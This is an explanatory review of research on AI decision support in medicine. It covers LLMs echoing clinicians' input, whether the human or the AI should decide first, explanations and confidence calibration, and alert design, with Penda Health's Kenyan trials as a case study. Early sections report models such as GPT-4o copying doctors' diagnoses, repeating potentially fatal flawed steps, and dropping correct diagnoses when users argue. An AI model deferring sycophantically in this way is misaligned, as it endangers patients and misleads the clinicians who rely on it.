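The AI-second group may have done worse on actionable decisions because the AI gave them a worse second opinion. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group and checked whether the list of diagnoses the AI was meant to produce independently included the doctor's three. It included all three in 48% of AI-second cases but only 3% of AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen any doctor's answers.

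An LLM's output depends on everything in its input, including text it has been told to disregard. A doctor who gives the AI three diagnoses and sees it list the same three will probably take this as confirmation, even if the AI has largely copied them. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also treated overlapping evidence as independent, but the AI in that experiment had not seen their answers.

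Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much such copying matters. They ran 61 published hospital cases through 21 configurations of eight models, with various reasoning settings. Each configuration analysed every case without input, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and with flawed input. The flawed input recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take and left out the correct diagnosis. The prompt always asked for an independent analysis.

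With the expert's input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they copied it from the expert's list. With the flawed input, they included it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

Some models also repeated flawed steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

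Arguing with the AI was a poor way to find out who was right. GPT-4o always abandoned a wrong diagnosis when the doctor argued for the right one, but it also abandoned a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on abandoned a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted just over a quarter of valid corrections. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may handle flawed input better, but the models differed so much that a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

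Two measures helped. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the doctor was not confident in their reasoning. In the three models tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to flawed input and kept the benefit of expert input. The other measure was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the expert's helpful steps. Neither measure fully solved the problem, and stating uncertainty did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

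### When does the order matter?

The veterinary radiologists followed the AI less when they decided first, but in an experiment in China, doctors who decided first followed the AI more. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, an LLM-based agent that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had the output from the start.

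Accuracy was similar, with the leading diagnosis correct in 48% to 56% of cases for the doctors who decided first and in 45% to 62% for those with the concurrent display. PULSE alone scored 57%, and unaided junior specialists averaged 35%. The doctors who decided first ended up much closer to PULSE. Only one of the two, doctor or PULSE, was right in 6% to 15% of their cases, compared with 12% to 37% with the concurrent display.

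One plausible reason for the opposite result is that PULSE was right far more often than the junior specialists, so they had good reason to defer to it, whereas the veterinary radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI. People may also be more likely to reconsider when they reread a single hard case with a written analysis than when they check 33 scores against boxes they have already ticked. But Huang and colleagues had different doctors in each group, and only eleven in total, so individual habits could also explain the pattern.

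Deciding first also does little to protect people from a persuasive mistake by the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 71% to 83% when they answered again with an LLM's help. When the LLM's advice was wrong, doctors whose first answer was correct kept it 92% of the time if they judged that none of the cited sources supported that advice, but only 35% of the time if they judged that a source did.

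An immediate recommendation does not always stop experts from thinking. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment. Others saw several options to consider, or options to avoid. These formats were meant to leave more room for the physicians' own reasoning.

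Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56% of decisions, although always following it would have been optimal in only 32%. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment in 47%. For those who saw options to avoid, the rate was 43%, significantly lower than with a single recommendation. No format differed significantly from no AI. Physicians often improved a poor recommendation by adjusting it slightly. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". For experts who can recognise bad advice, a plain recommendation may serve the same purpose as a forcing step.

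The case for deciding first is strongest when the person is about as accurate as the AI but makes different mistakes, because each answer then adds information the other lacks. It is weaker when the AI is far more accurate, because the person's first answer is often wrong and may be hard to give up. Even then, an organisation could ask for a first answer on a sample of cases to keep checking whether the AI is helping.

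### What should the system hide, and from whom?

The experiments with LLMs suggest that if the person decides first, the software should also hide their answer from the AI. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's assessment before entering any human reasoning, at least with models that readily agree with the user. The doctor can still decide first if the software sends the case to the AI in a separate session, stores the result, and reveals it once the doctor has answered. The software can then ask the model to compare the two answers.

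Storing the AI's assessment before it receives the doctor's answer keeps the benefit of expert input, because the AI still receives the doctor's reasoning at the comparison stage. The stored assessment should stay on the screen unchanged, so that the doctor can tell it apart from the AI's later output.

The AI still needs the facts of the case, including symptoms, examination findings and test results. Separating these from opinions is hard because real medical records contain so many opinions. A referral note with the words "suspected pneumonia" reveals a colleague's diagnosis before the doctor has typed anything. Lopez and colleagues removed the clinicians' reasoning from their cases by hand. A hospital would need software to do this, and the software might also remove information the AI needs, such as why a doctor ordered a test.

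## Do explanations and confidence scores help people catch the AI's errors?

Explanations usually improve clinicians' opinion of an AI, but in most experiments they did little to help people notice its errors. Confidence scores can show which answers need a closer look if the scores match how often the AI is right and vary between cases.

### What can a system show besides its answer?

| What the user sees | How the software produces it | What the user can check |
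|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image regions (a heatmap) | Estimates how much each part of the image affected the output | Whether the AI used a medically relevant part |
| Feature weights | Divides a prediction into contributions from age, blood pressure and so on | Whether an influential value is wrong or out of date |
| Similar past cases | Finds stored cases that the model represents in nearly the same way | Whether those cases really resemble this one |
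| Confidence score | Turns the model's output into a probability | How this answer compares with others the AI has given |
| Cited sources | Searches a library, gives an LLM the best passages and asks which ones it used | Whether the passages support the answer |
| Written rationale | Has an LLM write reasons for the answer | Whether the stated facts match the patient's record |
| Risk estimate without a recommendation | Predicts an event, such as death in hospital | Whether the risk fits the user's own impression |
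| What-if controls | Recalculates after the user changes an input or a treatment | Whether the output changes in a sensible way |

Most of the research is on heatmaps. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of imaging AI, and 37 of them used methods that score the importance of each part of the input. Some of these methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes.

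Feature weights apply the same idea to a patient's record. Suppose a model gives the average patient a 10% risk of sepsis and this patient a 30% risk. SHAP, a common method, divides the 20-point difference among the inputs, perhaps +12 for a blood test, +10 for age and −2 for a normal temperature. A doctor who knows that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples can then discount the 12 points from the blood test. The weights describe how the inputs affected the model's estimate, so a large weight does not mean that the factor causes sepsis.

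### Can people spot a bad reason?

The argument for explanations is that a wrong answer will often come with a visibly bad reason. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Explanations help users catch errors only if they reflect what the model did, they are worse for wrong answers than for right ones, and users notice the difference and act on it.

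Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether users notice when a model is biased. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician first had two cases without AI, then six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

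Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or took away.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs. According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap is meant to communicate as well as what it shows. Pneumonia is also plausible in an 85-year-old, so the diagnosis itself would not have prompted a closer look.

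*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, compared several forms of AI output. In the experiment, 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, assigned images of skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from an AI. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the AI gave a probability for each diagnosis. It did not improve when the AI gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or when it retrieved similar images with known diagnoses.

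The malignancy score did not give participants the diagnosis they needed, though it might help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy. With the similar images, participants had to work out the diagnosis themselves. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds on each case with the images and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities. They also opened fewer of the images as the test went on, which would probably make the images less useful for checking the AI.

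### What have newer experiments found?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations often increase clinicians' trust in AI, but found no clear evidence that they stop people from accepting wrong advice. Trust increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations prevent people from accepting wrong advice. Two found that they helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The evidence is also weak, since about 60% of the 51 studies had a high risk of bias, mostly because so few clinicians took part.

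Most studies reported better decisions, but the apparent benefit of explanations depends on what they are compared with. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap added less than 1 point, which was not significant, but a study without the prediction-only condition would have shown only the total gain of 6 points. Of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the heatmap, 31% were wrong. In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who were given an accurate AI with heatmaps during routine work did not change their diagnoses at all.

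Some results are better. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's answer alone. They followed more of its right answers and overruled more of its wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes another clinician study in which explanations improved performance across correct and incorrect advice. But the largest experiment of this kind that Ud Din and colleagues found, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, showed no reduction in over-reliance from heatmaps. (They left it out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand.)

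The results may differ because a heatmap, like a mark on a colonoscopy video, helps most when it points to something the user can verify, such as a lung lesion. In Jabbour's study, clinicians had to infer from a coloured patch that the model was using the patient's age. Romeo and Conti's conclusion from 35 studies of automation bias is compatible with this. They found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving accuracy, but that greater effort to verify its advice reduces complacency.

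The choice of cases can also make explanations look more helpful than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI was right, so an explanation that just made people follow the AI more often would have raised accuracy. To test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice, a study has to include some.

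### Do written reasons and citations do better?

An LLM can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented to them, but that the explanations contained nontrivial errors. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the broader problem of persuasive explanations leading people to trust advice more than they should.

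The format of an explanation seems to affect how people feel about it more than what they decide. In Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 Chinese general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with a chatbot that presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Doctors trusted the highlighted text most and took longest with the flowchart, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy was above 95% even when the chatbot was less reliable, so the cases were probably too easy to reveal a difference.

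Citations seem more promising because they point to evidence outside the model. The dermatology experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested CORA, an LLM-based system that searches guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages behind its answer. Doctors usually abandoned a correct first answer if they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. Apparent support also helped them correct their own mistakes. Doctors who started out wrong switched to CORA's right answer 77% of the time when they saw a supporting source and 34% when they did not.

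CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors judged at least one source supportive, and on 66% of the others, so the doctors had good reason to consider the citations. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the doctors did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that did.

Under-reliance caused more errors than false reliance, although the title emphasises false reliance. In 219 decisions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these, and doctors failed to adopt its answer in 61. In the other 48, the doctor's first answer was right, and doctors gave it up in 17. Their final answers were right in 141 of the 219 decisions, whereas always following CORA would have given 171. Citations that helped doctors recognise good advice could therefore have improved accuracy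 more than citations that only helped them reject bad advice.

Every doctor saw citations, so the experiment cannot show how doctors would have behaved without citations. The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. A better test would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages merely on the same topic, or no passages.

### What does "90% sure" mean?

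A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Among answers marked 90%, nine in ten should be correct, and in general

P(answer is correct | score = *s*) = *s*.

A hospital can check whether confidence scores are calibrated by grouping past answers by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of answers that were right. But even with calibrated scores, about one in ten answers marked 90% will be wrong, and someone who knows nothing else about the cases has no reason to doubt one of those answers more than another.

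Calibration alone does not make a score useful either. An AI that is right in 85 of 100 cases and marks every answer 85% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a doctor choose which answers to check. If it instead marks 60 answers 95% and the other 40 answers 70%, and is calibrated at both levels, about 3 of the first group and 12 of the second will be wrong. A doctor who rechecks only the 40 less certain answers will then review about 12 of the 15 errors, but will still need some way of recognising them, such as a second test or a colleague's opinion.

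Calibrated probabilities also help with decisions that have to be made under uncertainty. If a biopsy that finds cancer brings a benefit *B* and an unnecessary one does harm *C*, a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of cancer *p* satisfies *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a biopsy's benefit to a patient with cancer is 19 times its harm to a patient without it, a biopsy is worth doing when the risk of cancer is above 5%. The doctor can apply this rule without knowing which patients have cancer, but if the model estimates the risk at 3% when it is really 8%, the doctor will skip biopsies that are worth doing.

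People respond to confidence scores. In the skin lesion experiment, Tschandl and colleagues found that participants changed their diagnosis more often when the AI gave its top choice a much higher probability than theirs. When the AI disagreed with them, they usually kept their diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third. Following the scores in this way is sensible when they are reliable. But when the researchers rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one, participants at every level of experience did worse with the AI's help than without it.

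A model can also lose its calibration when it is used on new patients. The same AI named the correct diagnosis for 76% of the standard test images but only 54% of photographs that patients had taken themselves. If its confidence scores had stayed as high on the patients' photographs, they would have greatly overstated its accuracy. An LLM's statement that it is "90% sure" also needs to be tested against its actual accuracy, because the number is generated text and may not match any measured success rate.

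### Supporting the reasoning instead of recommending an answer

Explanations usually accompany a recommendation that the user still has to accept or reject. Another approach is to give people information they can use while they are forming a view. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies eight kinds of such information, called reasoning cues, for the treatment of sepsis. They include features that make a patient unusual, risk scores, what other clinicians did for similar patients, and differences in risk between treatments.

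The system found the 100 past patients whose records most resembled the current one. If 30 of them had died, it could report a 30% risk of death. When a physician selected a treatment, the system recalculated the risk using only the similar patients who had received that treatment. The figure is easy to understand but not necessarily a reliable guide to treatment. If doctors mostly gave a drug to healthier patients, those patients would have done better even if the drug had no effect.

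After observing six intensive care teams, the researchers asked 25 physicians near the end of their training to think aloud through four difficult cases. Each physician saw a different AI display in each of three cases and none in the fourth. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had shown none. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for further evidence, decided that the problem had resolved, and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. By contrast, the researchers saw no effect from a cue listing the ways a patient was typical.

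Moderate risk scores sometimes led physicians to gather more information, for example by giving a small amount of fluid and watching the response. A calibrated probability near 50% can therefore be useful even though it doesn't settle the diagnosis or treatment.

The choice of which options to display can influence treatment even when the system makes no recommendation. For another patient, all the displays mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

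The study did not measure whether any of these changes were improvements. The sepsis experiment with 228 physicians described earlier did measure the quality of decisions, and physicians made fewer optimal choices when given a list of options to avoid than when given a single recommendation. Designs based on reasoning cues therefore still need testing.

Evaluative designs list the evidence for and against each option. For a possible pneumonia, the software might set a fever and a shadow on the X-ray against a normal white blood cell count. Ud Din and colleagues describe one such "judicial" system that improved accuracy and helped clinicians trust the AI more appropriately than a single prediction did, though only ten clinicians took part. A related system, tested with 16 clinicians, showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. These were the two studies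 in the review that found a safety benefit.

Showing explanations for several diagnoses probably helps because users have to compare them instead of looking for reasons to accept one. But it can make an unlikely diagnosis seem as credible as a likely one, since an LLM can write equally fluent paragraphs for diagnoses with 95% and 5% probabilities. The display should therefore include the probabilities if the model has reliable ones.

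### What are explanations good for if accuracy does not rise?

Heatmaps and feature weights are usually post hoc explanations, in which a separate method approximates how the model reached its output. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that these explanations must be partly wrong, since a completely faithful one would be the model itself. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful. It can sometimes help users predict how the output will change when the inputs do, and clinicians can cite it as part of the evidence for a decision. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. But a doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions, which is not possible with a heatmap, so the comparison has limits.

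Explanations also help people contest a result. A patient who learns that a risk model counted an earlier heart attack can point out that it never happened, and an applicant refused a loan can dispute an income figure. Explanations can help in this way even if they don't make doctors or loan officers more accurate on average, but they need to reflect what actually drove the result. Otherwise people may waste effort disputing a factor that barely affected it.

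Explanations may help auditors more than they help the clinicians who use the AI. Each clinician in Jabbour's experiment saw only three biased predictions, any of which could have seemed reasonable. Someone reviewing several hundred heatmaps from the same model would be much more likely to notice that it kept highlighting bone. But Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues suggesting that explanations may fail to reveal misleading patterns nobody suspects. An audit should also compare the model's predictions with outcomes by age and other characteristics, which could reveal the bias without any heatmaps.

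Studying many explanations can also teach people about a disease. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their AI drew on the skin around a lesion more when predicting actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage, than when predicting other conditions. They taught medical students to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and the students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

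## When should the AI interrupt with a warning?

An AI should interrupt when it finds a problem that is serious enough to justify stopping the user and that the user still has time to fix. Even then, the warning may achieve little, because people who get many unhelpful alerts start to ignore them all (alert fatigue).

An alert system stays silent until it detects a problem. Its designers choose a trigger, the event that makes the software check the case, such as a new laboratory result. They also set a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before a warning appears, and a severity level for how urgent the warning looks. They then decide whether the warning blocks the next step. A prescribing program might put a small note beside a mild drug interaction, but refuse to send a dangerous prescription until the doctor has responded.

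### Why most alerts for rare conditions are false

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and an alert system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 false alerts. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of patients have the condition, the sensitivity is *s* and the specificity is *c*, then

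share of alerts that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, the same system would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 67% of its alerts would be correct. An alert that works well in intensive care can therefore be a nuisance on a general ward, where fewer patients have the condition.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more cases. The second column below shows how it might change the results for the original 1,000 patients.

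| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 38% |

The low threshold detects more cases, but the high one may help more patients. If doctors act on half of the alerts at the low threshold, where 14% are correct, they treat 8 of the 20 patients. If they act on 90% of the alerts at the high threshold, where 38% are correct, they treat about 11.

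With an alert that is right only 14% of the time, doctors would check about seven patients for each case found. That is worthwhile if the check takes a minute and the condition is deadly. The rule for biopsies also applies here, but the harm *C* now includes the chance that a false alert makes the doctor dismiss the next one.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an obvious candidate for alerts because it can kill quickly and early antibiotics help. Epic, whose records software runs in many American hospitals, developed a widely used model to predict it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. It flagged 18% of the stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. These figures describe the original model, which Epic revised in 2022.

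TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better record. It prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues covered about 6,900 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study was observational, and better-staffed wards may both answer alerts faster and give better care.

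### Help on request at Penda Health

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both help on request and automatic alerts. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for about three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its records software in 2019 and 2020. Adherence to national guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality programmes, but the trees covered few of the problems patients brought.

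In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used an LLM to comment on a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues reported that it was used in about 60% of visits. But *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found from system logs that use started slowly, rising from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months.

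Interviews suggested that clinicians often skipped the button when a case looked familiar. Help on request has this weakness because people ask only when they suspect they need it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose, seen after Penda had made the checks automatic. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, so she would have had little reason to click a button. A notice prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

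Even when clinicians used the button to ask for advice, they made no changes to their notes in response in 62% of consultations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure from a physician review of 1,469 such consultations. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the consultations, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the potentially harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones.

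This comparison probably overstates how much bad advice sways clinicians. The researchers audited the most serious cases, and most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changes nothing counts as following such advice, while following beneficial advice usually takes extra work.

### How Penda designed the automatic alerts

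In January 2025, Penda released a second version that checked every visit in the background. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red response appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but they could leave their decision unchanged.

The green tick shows that the AI found nothing wrong. Without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added the yellow level because its first design had only red pop-ups, which left no way to mention less serious problems without interrupting.

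Penda took several attempts to find the right trigger. It first considered having the AI check the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Checking too early would produce warnings about unfinished notes. Penda settled on running a check whenever the clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moved to another part of the screen.

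This trigger could cause repeated red alerts. An alert about an earlier field could appear while the clinician was typing in the next one. Clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the unfinished field, which set off another check and often another red alert. Penda found the problem in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

Like the choice of trigger, speed affected whether a warning arrived in time to be useful. When many clinicians used the system at once, its answers came too late, so Penda rewrote the software to bring the average wait below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

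A sepsis model produces a score, so a hospital can adjust its alert threshold by changing a number. Penda set its thresholds through written instructions to GPT-4o, with examples of what should count as red, yellow or green. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, stayed red because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda relaxed the rule for missing patient history details because it had produced too many alerts. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions another unhelpful alert, for missing blood pressure in children, which Penda does not routinely measure.

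### The 2025 quality study

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings often didn't fix the problems. The final check was still red in 35% to 40% of visits, both for them and for clinicians without alerts. Penda then sent experienced colleagues to coach clinicians and told each clinician how often they left problems unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with a red final check fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

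To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. In the first month, clinicians with alerts made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but neither reduction was statistically significant. After that month, the reductions were 16% and 13%. The coaching seems to have mattered a great deal for diagnosis and treatment, though Penda was also still fixing the software during the first month. Errors in taking histories and ordering tests were already 17% and 14% lower in the first month, and both reductions were significant.

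The ratings also show how informative the colours were. The table gives the share of visits with an error, grouped by the colour of the last check in each category.

| Last check | Diagnosis | Treatment | Tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red visits contained about twice as many errors as green ones, but the colours gave almost no information about errors in tests. Physicians also found treatment errors in a third of the visits where the software flagged none, and a clinician who took the green tick as approval would miss these errors.

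Clinicians with alerts also seemed to learn from them. The share of their visits in which at least one category began with a red response fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Their notes also got longer. They may have become better clinicians, learned what to write to avoid a pop-up, or both, since recording a child's temperature can avoid a pop-up and also help with the diagnosis.

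UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the improvement. The published reductions imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without alerts and 49% with them. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, but if the raters consistently preferred fuller notes, clinicians with alerts could look better than they were.

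The alerts lengthened visits from a median of 13.0 minutes to 16.4. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the alert group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that measured what happened to patients. The trial was cluster-randomised, which means it assigned groups instead of individuals. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the alerts, and each patient was in the same arm as the officer who saw them. If the same officer had worked both ways, lessons from the alerts would have carried over to patients in the control arm.

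The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that led to a return visit, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

The adjusted odds ratio, however, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in the two arms, and for rare events a ratio of 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures with the AI. The unadjusted ratio was 1.08, or slightly more failures with the AI.

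The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. The researchers randomised officers, not clinics, so the two arms had different mixes of clinics. Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI arm but 9% in the control arm, while Pipeline clinic supplied 2% in the AI arm and 13% in the control arm. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the difference between the raw totals partly reflects the mix of clinics and not the effect of the AI. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

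| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 failures in 3,000 (1%) | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) |

The AI reduces failures at both clinics, but the AI arm has more failures overall because most of its patients attend Clinic A. An uneven mix like this is the most likely reason for the reversal in the trial, although differences between officers may also have contributed.

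The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The individual estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The six Kenyan family physicians who judged the outcomes also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The LLM cost about 4 cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both arms, so the extra time seen in the earlier study largely disappeared.

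### What happened after 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged whether the officers' response to each was justified. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5%.

| Officer's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
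| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Overall, the panel judged 71.6% of the responses unjustified. In less than a third of these, the officer refused the advice outright. In most of the others, the officer followed only part of it, perhaps adding a missing diagnosis but not ordering the recommended test. A count of overrides would miss this under-reliance. Forcing officers to acknowledge a pop-up therefore got most of them to follow some of the advice, but not all of it. Alerts might work better if they put the most important action first or asked for only one.

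The officers may have had good reasons that the panel could not see, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test, or an examination that the officer had done but not recorded. The panel could also see the LLM's advice when it judged each response, which could have swayed its opinion. And advice can be safe and appropriate without being important. Njeri told NPR that she found about half of the recommendations helpful, although they were seldom wrong.

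The panel's figures on false alarms are encouraging, but they don't measure sensitivity. The panel reviewed only alerts that appeared, so it could not count the problems the software missed.

### Why did better notes not clearly help patients?

The AI may have helped, but the trial may have been too small to show it. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The AI probably didn't halve failures, though, because an effect that large falls outside the trial's confidence interval.

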